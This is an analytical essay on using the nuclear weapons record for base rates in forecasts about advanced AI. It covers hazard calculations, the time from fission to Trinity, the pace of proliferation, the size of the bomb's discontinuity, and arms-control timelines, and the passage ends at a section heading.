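# Nuclear weapons as a source of base rates for forecasts about advanced AI

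## Base rates, reference classes and the nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the best documented case of a new technology that was both dangerous and strategically decisive. Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the United States built and used the first bombs in 1945, and the decades since have produced a long record of tests, accidents, crises and treaties. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work, including AI research. It has no such record, so forecasters often draw on the nuclear one.

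The numbers that AI forecasters borrow from the nuclear record are mostly base rates. A base rate is how often a type of event has happened per unit of time or per opportunity, such as accidents per year or wars per crisis. The reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate. Taking the outside view means starting a forecast from that record before looking at the details of the case at hand.

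In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he stumbled on the outside view, the idea of forecasting from the record of similar cases. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he had each member write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert, whose own estimate had been close to everyone else's, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman regards the close match with the other teams' times as a fluke. He makes the more modest claim that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about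 the case.

The advice is hard to follow because decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, as Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) observed in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*. Sometimes the problem really is unusual. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the outside view for most projects but concedes that this approach can miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent. Many people would place advanced AI in that category.

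Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, considered reference classes including the large animals that died out after humans arrived, recalls of cars and drugs, and earlier inventions that had seemed threatening. His starting estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them.

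Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction by AI is so unlike anything in the past that it has no reference class, though they allow that this is a matter of degree. They contrast it with car insurance, where an insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers. That method works to the extent that the process behind past accidents resembles the process behind future ones. Their argument is strong against using nuclear base rates to forecast extinction, but weaker against using them to forecast how long rival governments take to copy a weapon or sign a treaty, because governments have done both many times.

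### From a rate to a probability

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of time or activity in which they could have happened, measured in units such as years, crises or weapon-years. Unlike a probability, a rate can be greater than one, as when an air force has three accidents in a year. A probability means little without a stated period. Much of the argument about nuclear war uses the annual hazard, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

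To get from an annual hazard to a longer period, work out the chance that nothing happens. If the hazard is p, a single year passes quietly with probability 1 − p. If the hazard stays the same, T years in a row pass quietly with probability (1 − p)^T. The probability of at least one event in T years is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^T

A hazard of 1% a year gives a 63.4% chance of at least one event in a century (1 − 0.99^100). This is lower than the 100% people often expect because, although such events average one per century, some centuries would have two or three and more than a third would have none. The cumulative chance passes one half in year 69. For small risks, multiplying the annual risk by the number of years is close enough. At 0.1% a year, this gives 10% over a century, while the exact calculation gives 9.5%.

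The formula also converts a probability over several years into an annual one, which makes forecasts over different periods comparable. A 1 in 6 chance between 2023 and 2070, the top of Freitas-Groff's range, is equivalent to about 0.39% a year.

Both directions assume a constant hazard, which describes the Cold War poorly and AI perhaps even worse. Uncertainty about p also matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average is 1%, but the chance of an event within a century is 47%, well below the 63.4% for a known hazard of 1%. This is because raising the annual hazard from 1% to 1.9% increases the century probability by less than lowering it to 0.1% reduces it.

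Some dangers do not accumulate by the year at all. Freitas-Groff keeps annual risks apart from the risk attached to a single event, such as the invention of a technology. If most of the danger from advanced AI comes when someone first builds it, an annual figure from the nuclear record has the wrong exposure, and compounding it over more years will not help. (An event that has never happened raises a further difficulty, since zero divided by any exposure is zero; estimating its rate takes a special rule.)

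### Nuclear weapons in brief

A neutron that hits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium-235 can split it, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. With enough of the right material packed together, the reaction multiplies until the material blows itself apart. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a state that wants a bomb must either enrich uranium or make plutonium in a reactor. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing it takes large plants, which other governments can look for.

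States keep nuclear weapons chiefly for deterrence, the threat of retaliation so destructive that no enemy attacks. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack or could be launched before it landed. This is why states put nuclear weapons on submarines and keep warheads on high alert, though high alert makes a false alarm dangerous.

SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, an annual survey from a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they held about 12,187 weapons at the start of 2026. The United States and Russia held almost 86% of these, and 2,100 to 2,200 of the total were on high alert. These figures are estimates because most of the nine states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles.

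The main dates are these:

- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, find the first evidence of fission.
- July 1945: the United States tests a bomb in New Mexico. In August it destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has detonated a nuclear weapon against an enemy since, a record that goes by the name of non-use.
- 1946: the United States proposes the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejects it.
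- 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first bomb.
- 1962: the Cuban Missile Crisis brings the two superpowers close to war.
- 1968: states begin signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members to staying without the bomb.
- 1986: the world total peaks at about 70,300 warheads, by the estimate of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. Most of the later reduction came in the 1990s.
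- 2021: a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright comes into force. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), and none of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them.
- February 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expires.
- November 2026: China, Russia and the United States announce a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contains no steps toward limits. It does repeat a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

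### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is the fullest survey of the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more, and found 43 works that met her criteria. Each is mainly about AI risk or governance and draws explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defines broadly enough to include Cold War arms races.

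Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. The first group studies the early years, from fission to the failure of the Baruch Plan, for what they suggest about controlling a technology that is still taking shape. It includes *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022). According to Hatz, Ord concluded from the success of Soviet spying on the American bomb project that secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind. The second group adapts deterrence strategy to a contest between AI powers. The third looks for models of international institutions and agreements, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. The last group draws lessons for domestic AI safety from the regulation of nuclear power plants.

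Hatz reports policy lessons from these works, such as avoiding proposals that lock in one country's lead, or controlling chips as governments control fissile material. She reports almost no rates or probabilities. Her selection rules partly explain this, because she excluded works that made no explicit recommendations for AI governance or risk reduction, and so would have excluded a paper that only computed a base rate.

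Hatz defends the analogy against critics who find the two technologies too different, and her defence is good for policy lessons. The nuclear case supplies concepts and warnings and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires close similarity. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. But transfer, the use of a nuclear figure as a starting estimate for the matching question about AI, requires the two processes to be alike in whatever respect determines the figure.

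More recent work shows the same split. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for relying on nuclear precedents: the stakes are comparable, no other field has so long a record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and people in AI already have intuitions about deterrence. The third reason makes the analogy convenient to use in an argument, but it does not make a numerical estimate more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, who often compared the two technologies but stressed that private companies lead AI research, whereas governments led the development of the bomb, and that the risks of AI are far less certain.

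A few people do derive numbers from past cases. Oliver Guest, in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, estimated that a signed agreement would take around four years from a sharp rise in concern about AI, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He began with five reference classes and then adjusted, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate quickly. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Uppsala, reviewed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 with military AI in mind and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, suggests as one reference class the speed at which nuclear technology moved from peaceful to military use. That is a strange choice, since the bomb came years before the first nuclear power station, and it shows how easily a poor choice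 of reference class can make a figure wrong before any calculation.

Hatz also repeats a caution from earlier authors that the nuclear age happened only once. How much this matters depends on the base rate being estimated. The first successful bomb project is a single observation, which cannot give a distribution. The spread of the bomb gives at least nine observations. Accidents and treaties give dozens, though all of them come from the same few decades and often from the same two governments.

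People most want to know whether nuclear weapons will be used, and that is where the data are thinnest. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that states have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict, so forecasters have almost nothing to calibrate against. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

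### Six figures and what they are for

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and do a growing share of those companies' research. They do not yet match skilled people across most intellectual work, so the arrival of advanced AI is still something to forecast.

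The nuclear record yields six figures that bear on that forecast. Each depends on what a forecaster counts and from when.

| Figure from the nuclear record | What to count | Question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to weapon | Years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb | Once the route to advanced AI is visible, how long until someone builds it? |
| Size of the jump | Explosive power of the first bomb against what came before | Will advanced AI break sharply with earlier progress or continue it? |
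| Pace of spread | States acquiring the bomb, and their delay behind the first | How long would the first developer's lead last? |
| Frequency of near misses and accidents | Events per year, per weapon-year or per crisis | How often should one expect serious AI incidents, and how many would end in catastrophe? |
| Years without wartime use | Years, or crises, since August 1945 | How long can restraint hold once several rivals have a dangerous capability? |
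| Time to arms control agreements | Years from the first proposal, or the first talks, to signature or entry into force | How soon could states conclude a binding agreement on AI? |

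## How long it took to get from fission to a bomb

The first atomic bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The bomb took between just under three years and almost twelve to develop, depending on which event a forecaster starts from.

| Starting event | Date | Time to Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
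| Hahn and Strassmann find fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| A Paris team publishes evidence that fission frees enough neutrons for a chain reaction | April 1939 | 6 years 3 months |
| President Roosevelt receives Einstein's letter about atomic bombs | October 1939 | 5 years 9 months |
| Roosevelt authorises a bomb | January 1942 | 3 years 6 months |
| The Army puts General Leslie Groves in charge | September 1942 | 2 years 10 months |
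| Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustains a chain reaction | December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in Britain, thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He kept the idea secret, and little came of it for five years. The discovery of fission is a better starting point because it let physicists describe a bomb, which they quickly did. By the end of April 1939, scientists had raised the possibility of a bomb with the US Navy and the German War Office, as Reed (2020) recounts in *Piles of piles*, a history of early reactor experiments.

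The US government did very little for half of the time between the discovery of fission and the bomb. Ord divides the period into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The United States spent $15 million before the major commitment and $1.8 billion during it, more than a hundred times as much. The figure of 6 years 7 months therefore reflects the government's hesitation as well as the difficulty of building the bomb.

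The date of authorisation is uncertain. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* gives 19 January 1942. The evidence is a short handwritten note from Roosevelt, and Reed has asked whether its date might be 19 June. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes the note as only a tentative go-ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts final approval in December 1942, which would cut the interval to 2 years 7 months. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that no single decision created the American project.

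### Which steps were hard

Ord mapped the bomb's prerequisites as a tree. Any bomb needed the basic concepts of fission and the chain reaction, a major political commitment, and a way to build the weapon from either uranium-235 or plutonium. He judged the difficulty of each step from how long it took, how many of the competing programmes failed at it, and the details of the case.

Fission was the hardest idea. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought they were making heavier elements, and four years passed before anyone proved otherwise. Once fission was known, the chain reaction was easy to think of. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it before 1939, but when the news of fission spread, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each did so within about a week.

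The Americans developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time and dropped them three days apart. The uranium bomb was simple to design, since it only had to fire one piece of uranium-235 into another, but the uranium-235 was hard to get. It is chemically identical to the far more common uranium-238, and separating the two took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Plutonium was much cheaper to obtain, because ordinary chemistry can extract it from a reactor's used uranium. But it tends to react too early and fizzle unless explosives crush it inward with great speed and precision, a technique called implosion. Ord doubts that the Americans could have managed implosion in time without three particular experts.

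Some steps were hard only because people made mistakes. American scientists overlooked the need for fast neutrons in a uranium bomb for two years, until the British told them. The Soviets wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium because they considered only uniform mixtures in their designs. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on using centrifuges to separate uranium. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with existing engineering, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A cheaper route to the bomb was therefore feasible during the war, and physics would have allowed a shorter schedule.

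Political commitment was also hard to get. In 1941 Britain sent the United States its MAUD report, which explained how a bomb would work, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

Once the Americans took the bomb seriously, they predicted its date fairly well but greatly underestimated its cost. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that an all-out effort could produce bombs in quantity within three or four years, for $80 million to $130 million. Reed notes that the bombing of Hiroshima came three years and nine months after the report. The project cost at least 14 times the estimate, partly because the committee had left out plutonium. Its managers also spent more to save time by pursuing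 several methods in parallel. This is an awkward case for the outside view, because specialists got the date about right by reasoning from physics and engineering, with no earlier bomb project to consult.

### Five wartime efforts

All five of the war's major scientific powers worked on the bomb, and only the United States had one before the war ended.

Germany began early and had two rival groups at work by the spring of 1939. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons to serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. This left the Germans dependent on heavy water, most of it from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union in trouble, the army cut its funding for the project and gave up control of it. Six months later Werner Heisenberg, the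 project's leading physicist, told the munitions minister, Albert Speer, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. German scientists built about 20 experimental reactors by the end of the war, but none sustained a chain reaction.

Britain led on theory, launched a full weapons project in October 1941, and later joined the American one. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939, gave it much lower priority after the German invasion, and revived it in 1943 with about 20 scientists. Soviet spies then corrected the mistake about reactors. Japan had about 100 researchers working on the problem but very little uranium.

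One success in five attempts would be a base rate of 20%, but the count depends on what "attempt" means. The essay *Are you really in a race* argues that Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious wartime programme, and that fear of a German bomb led the United States to build one perhaps a decade sooner than it otherwise would have. If only an all-out effort counts as an attempt, one country made an attempt and it succeeded. The count of five also stops at the end of the war. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Trinity and Britain did so in 1952, so both were late rather than unsuccessful.

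### The later programmes, and those that never finished

The political scientist Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* covers 17 projects, ten of which succeeded. It times them from the decision to pursue the bomb to the first successful test or, in rare cases, to the first working weapon without a test. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) dates the start of each programme to when the top leader authorised it or, for secretive states, to when nuclear activity visibly increased. R Documentation's page on the *nuclearWeaponStates* dataset gives a third set of dates. The last column below shows the shortest and longest durations from the three sources, using each source's own start and end years.

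| State | Start year (Hymans) | Years to first weapon (Hymans) | Disputed: other start years | Range of durations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | none | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | 1943 | 4–6 |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | 1941, 1947 | 5–11 |
| France | 1954 | 6 | 1956 or later | 4 or less to 6 |
| China | 1955 | 9 | 1956 | 8–9 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | 1949, 1955 | 11–30 |
| India | 1964 | 10 | 1962 | 10–24 |
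| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | none | 15–26 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | 1971 | 5–8 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | 1982 | 26–29 |

The estimates for Israel vary the most. Jo and Gartzke count from 1955, when a secret project began recruiting scientists, to 1966, when Israel had the components of a bomb ready to assemble. The R dataset runs from the end of Israel's first war in 1949 to 1979, when an American satellite detected a flash that may have been an Israeli test. India's prime minister cancelled the country's project in 1966 and authorised another in 1972, two years before India's first test. Jo and Gartzke do not count India as a nuclear state until 1988, when it had weapon components ready for quick assembly. For France, R Documentation cites a secret agreement with Israel after the Suez Crisis of 1956, at most four years before the first French test in 1960.

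Later projects were slower, although one would expect the spread of knowledge to make them faster. The successful projects in Hymans's data took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans blames the slowdown on political leaders who interfered with their scientists. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium. China was poor and in turmoil, but it succeeded in nine years under a general who deferred to his experts.

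These averages leave out every project that failed. Statisticians call this problem censoring. When a government abandons a project after 12 years, the data show only that a bomb would have taken longer than that. Hymans lists six abandoned projects, in Libya (33 years), Yugoslavia (13), Brazil (12), Iraq (9), South Korea (8) and Syria (6). Iran's was still open after 26 years when he compiled the figures.

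One simple correction is to count the time that all 17 projects spent trying. The ten successful projects took 105 years in total, and the other seven ran for a total of 107. Ten bombs in 212 project-years is a rate of 4.7% a year, which implies an average wait of about 21 years, compared with 10.5 years for the successful projects alone.

That calculation assumes a constant chance of success each year. The Kaplan–Meier method, standard in medical trials, lets that chance vary with a project's age. It takes the successes in order of duration and, for each one, calculates the fraction of projects still running at that age that then succeeded. On Hymans's figures, the estimated share of projects without a bomb falls below half in year 15, whereas the median for the successes alone is 7.5 years.

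Both methods treat an abandoned project as no less promising than one that continued. That assumption is doubtful for Iraq, whose project was failing anyway, but more plausible for South Korea, which gave its up in 1975 after the United States guaranteed its protection.

The estimate also depends on which projects are counted. Hymans reports that all seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, but Jo and Gartzke also count programmes in Germany, Japan, Sweden and Taiwan that began before 1970 and never produced a bomb. Adding those four and Romania's later programme to Hymans's data raises the average wait from 21 years to about 26. Including states that only considered a bomb would lower the success rate further. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate* (2017) reports that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons.

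The American project, which AI forecasters usually have in mind, is the fastest by Hymans's dates. This is partly a selection effect, since the first country to finish is likely to have worked unusually fast. A similar bias affects the choice of the bomb as a precedent. Physicists have pursued fusion power since the early 1950s without yet supplying a grid with electricity, and few people use it to estimate how long it takes to turn a breakthrough into a working technology.

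### What would play the part of fission in AI

To apply the nuclear interval to AI, a forecaster has to choose a starting event. Five candidates follow, each with the date 6 years 7 months later.

| Candidate for AI's "fission" | Date | Implied arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | September 2012 | April 2019 |
| Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models | June 2017 | January 2024 |
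| OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws, which predict how language models improve with size, data and computing power | January 2020 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | June 2029 |
| OpenAI releases o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering | September 2024 | April 2031 |

The implied dates span 12 years, and three of them have passed without advanced AI. Discarding the candidates that gave those three dates does not fix the method, because it leaves only the most recent candidates. In 2018 the same procedure would have given 2019 and 2024.

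The choice of nuclear interval matters almost as much. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the interval from Roosevelt's authorisation to the bomb ends in May 2026, and the interval from Szilard's idea ends in September 2034. But Szilard's idea arguably corresponds to something much earlier than ChatGPT, such as Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and counting the same interval from that paper gives 1962.

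Each of these starting points works only if the remaining ideas are easier to find than the first one. This was true of fission, since plutonium, fast neutrons and implosion all took ingenuity, but physicists found them within a few years. If advanced AI needs only more computing power and better engineering, the period comparable to the one between fission and the bomb may have started years ago. If it still needs an idea as hard to find as fission was between 1934 and 1938, that period has not started, and nobody can say when it will.

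Forecasters would also benefit from knowing how much more progress advanced AI requires. In May 1939 a French physicist estimated that a bare sphere of uranium would need to weigh 44 tons to sustain an explosive reaction. Less than a year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that "a pound or two" would be enough if the reaction used fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. The MAUD report put the amount at 10 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, though it would have worked with less than half of that. So by 1941 scientists knew roughly how much material they had to make. AI has no equivalent figure. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as computing power grows, but not how small those errors must be before the model can do most intellectual work.

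A forecast also needs a clear end point. It is easy to tell whether a bomb has exploded, but advanced AI will probably arrive unevenly, able to do some kinds of work years before others. Two forecasters could therefore use the same starting event and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

### The money

Ord puts the American programme's cost at $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The Congressional Research Service gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The totals differ mainly because they cover different periods and use different price adjustments. Both sources put peak spending at about 0.4% of US GDP, but Ord places the peak in 1944 and the Congressional Research Service in 1946. Ord's date fits better with employment on the project, which peaked at about 125,000 people in June 1944.

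AI companies now spend far more than the Manhattan Project did. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists compared the project's total cost, under $50 billion in today's money, with more than $400 billion of AI data-centre investment. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. At that rate, companies spend more than the Manhattan Project's total cost every three weeks.

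Adjusting for the size of the economy narrows the gap, because the US economy is much larger than it was in 1944. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, 0.4% of US GDP is now about $122 billion a year. Spending of $1 trillion would be about eight times that, or 3.3% of US GDP, though some of the money is spent outside the United States.

The comparison still overstates AI's effort toward a single goal. The Manhattan Project existed to build a bomb, while much of the new computing capacity serves customers, and the top AI companies do not use most of it, according to Epoch AI. Commercial spending also depends on investors and revenue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

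Spending is one reason to doubt that AI will speed up as sharply as the bomb project did in the three and a half years before Trinity. The United States could accelerate the project that much because it had put so little effort into it before. A hundredfold increase in AI spending from $1 trillion a year would take most of the world's economic output. Epoch AI modelled a government project spending $244 billion a year for three years and found that it could pay for a training run thousands of times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but only about two years earlier than on the existing trend.

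AI development may be less limited by the supply of researchers than the Manhattan Project was. Ord argues that no wartime power could have found many more elite scientists within six and a half years, however much it spent. AI companies can run more copies of their models as they add chips. If those copies can replace scarce researchers, AI development could speed up in a way the Manhattan Project could not, and the nuclear interval would be too long an estimate for AI.

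## How large a jump the first bomb was

The first atomic bombs were thousands of times as powerful, kilogram for kilogram, as any earlier explosive. People who expect AI to advance suddenly often cite them as a precedent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has tried to measure the jump.

A technological discontinuity is an advance that takes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a discontinuity in years. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of more than 100 years large, and calls it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure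 surprising. This method requires a judgment about what the earlier trend was, which can greatly affect the result.

### Explosive power per kilogram

The relative effectiveness factor of an explosive is the mass of TNT that would do the work of one kilogram of it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives round figures. Over about a thousand years, the best factor rose from 0.5 to 2. In 1945 it reached about 4,500. If progress before the bomb was exponential, meaning that it grew by a steady percentage each year, the number of years needed for the last step is

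1,000 × ln(4,500 / 2) ÷ ln(2 / 0.5) ≈ 5,600

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The estimate depends on the assumptions made about the earlier trend.

| Assumed trend before 1945 | Years of progress in the first bomb |
|---|---|
| Exponential, AI Impacts' data | about 7,000 |
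| Exponential, Grace's round figures | about 5,600 |
| Exponential, at the pace of the last century before the bomb | about 4,200 |
| Straight line, Grace's round figures | about 3 million |

The third row uses a figure from *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022), which found that conventional explosives gained 20% in energy per kilogram in the century before 1945. The jump is enormous on every row, but the exact number of years means little. If anything, these figures are too low, because they count the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the weight of the explosive in a conventional one.

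The jump also started a much faster trend. By 1960 the factor had reached 5 million, doubling about every year and a half after 1945. Fifteen of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts study had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress afterward.

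The bomb was one of ten events in the study that caused large, robust discontinuities. The others include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Great Eastern, an exceptionally large steamship. These discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance in a decade for any one trend. The researchers looked for abrupt cases, which makes the rate too high. But they also averaged over long stretches of history, which may make it too low for modern trends, since most of the jumps they found came after 1800. At 0.1% a year, someone following 40 unrelated trends would have about a one in three chance of seeing a large jump in at least one of them within a decade.

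### Explosive power per dollar

AI Impacts also looked at what the explosions cost. The prices below are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early atomic bomb, once the factories existed | $16,800 |
| The nine bombs built by 1946, including the cost of the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| 3,000 weapons that the United States planned in 2013 | $400 |

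By this measure the first bombs saved little or no money, and large savings came only later. AI Impacts admits that the evidence is thin. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, whether he knew what his bomb cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The TNT price comes from a congressional hearing and covers only the explosive, so conventional bombs may have cost much more than the table suggests. AI Impacts also had too few earlier prices to establish the trend it needed to calculate a discontinuity. The study therefore found no jump in cost-effectiveness, but it could not rule one out.

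Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, describes a theory that would explain a smooth cost trend. It imagines a range of possible projects that all get a little cheaper each year. People carry out each project as soon as it is worth the money, so nobody suddenly finds a bargain. New technologies can still be suddenly powerful, but only at great expense. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses this theory to argue against the idea that AI's economic value will jump, and cites the bomb as support.

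Grace had already pointed out that the bomb fits the theory badly. Nobody in 1930 was waiting for a nuclear weapon to get cheaper, because physicists did not think one was possible. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests instead that the costs were similar because the United States was at war and kept paying extra for speed until the bomb was about as expensive as ordinary explosives. If this is right, the match is poor evidence about how other technologies develop.

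### Grace's case against expecting the same from AI

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace mainly objects that people confuse the history of explosives with what happens inside a single bomb. A pile of fissile material does very little until it reaches a critical mass, and then the reaction runs far faster than the people who assembled it can act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has used this as an analogy for an AI that becomes good enough to improve itself and then sets off a rapid chain of further improvements. Whether or not the analogy is good, it does not depend on how the first bomb compared with TNT, and older explosives also work by chain reactions.

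The jump over TNT came instead from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, while uranium can release about 80 million. Grace's table of energy sources has nothing between the best chemical fuel, hydrogen, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the weakest nuclear source, at more than 580,000. Explosives therefore went from chemical to nuclear energy with no intermediate step. Grace knows of no similar gap in AI, and she concludes that the bomb's abruptness should barely raise anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will be equally abrupt.

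Critical mass may have contributed to the jump by ruling out feeble early bombs, but Grace argued that progress would have been very fast even without it. Physicists had known about fission for less than seven years when the first bomb exploded, so even if bombs had grown steadily stronger throughout that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. A month later she gave critical mass more weight, arguing that even centuries of low-budget research would never have produced a nuclear weapon only slightly better than TNT. A reader replied that the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with a yield of 10 tons of TNT. But the Davy Crockett was also small, and a second commenter thought its power per kilogram was closer to that of other nuclear weapons.

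Korzekwa explains the jump more by how the project was run than by physics. The first version of a new technology is usually terrible. The first transatlantic cable took a day to send a very short message, and the first laser made a spot too faint to photograph for publication. He considers the bomb the clearest exception and attributes this to secrecy, urgency and extremely scarce materials, which pushed the Manhattan Project to solve the practical problems before it tested anything. AI companies work under nearly opposite conditions. They can try out weak versions cheaply and sell them, and they release new models frequently. Korzekwa allows that a multi-billion-dollar government project might produce a first version powerful enough to be a global risk.

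Grace's argument is convincing, but it only removes the bomb as evidence for a jump in AI, which could still happen for other reasons. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump, the evolution of humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities were possible long before they arose by chance. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful, so they should make such gains as soon as they become possible. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether companies will find useful intermediate steps, and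 the history of explosives can't settle that.

### Whether cost was the right measure

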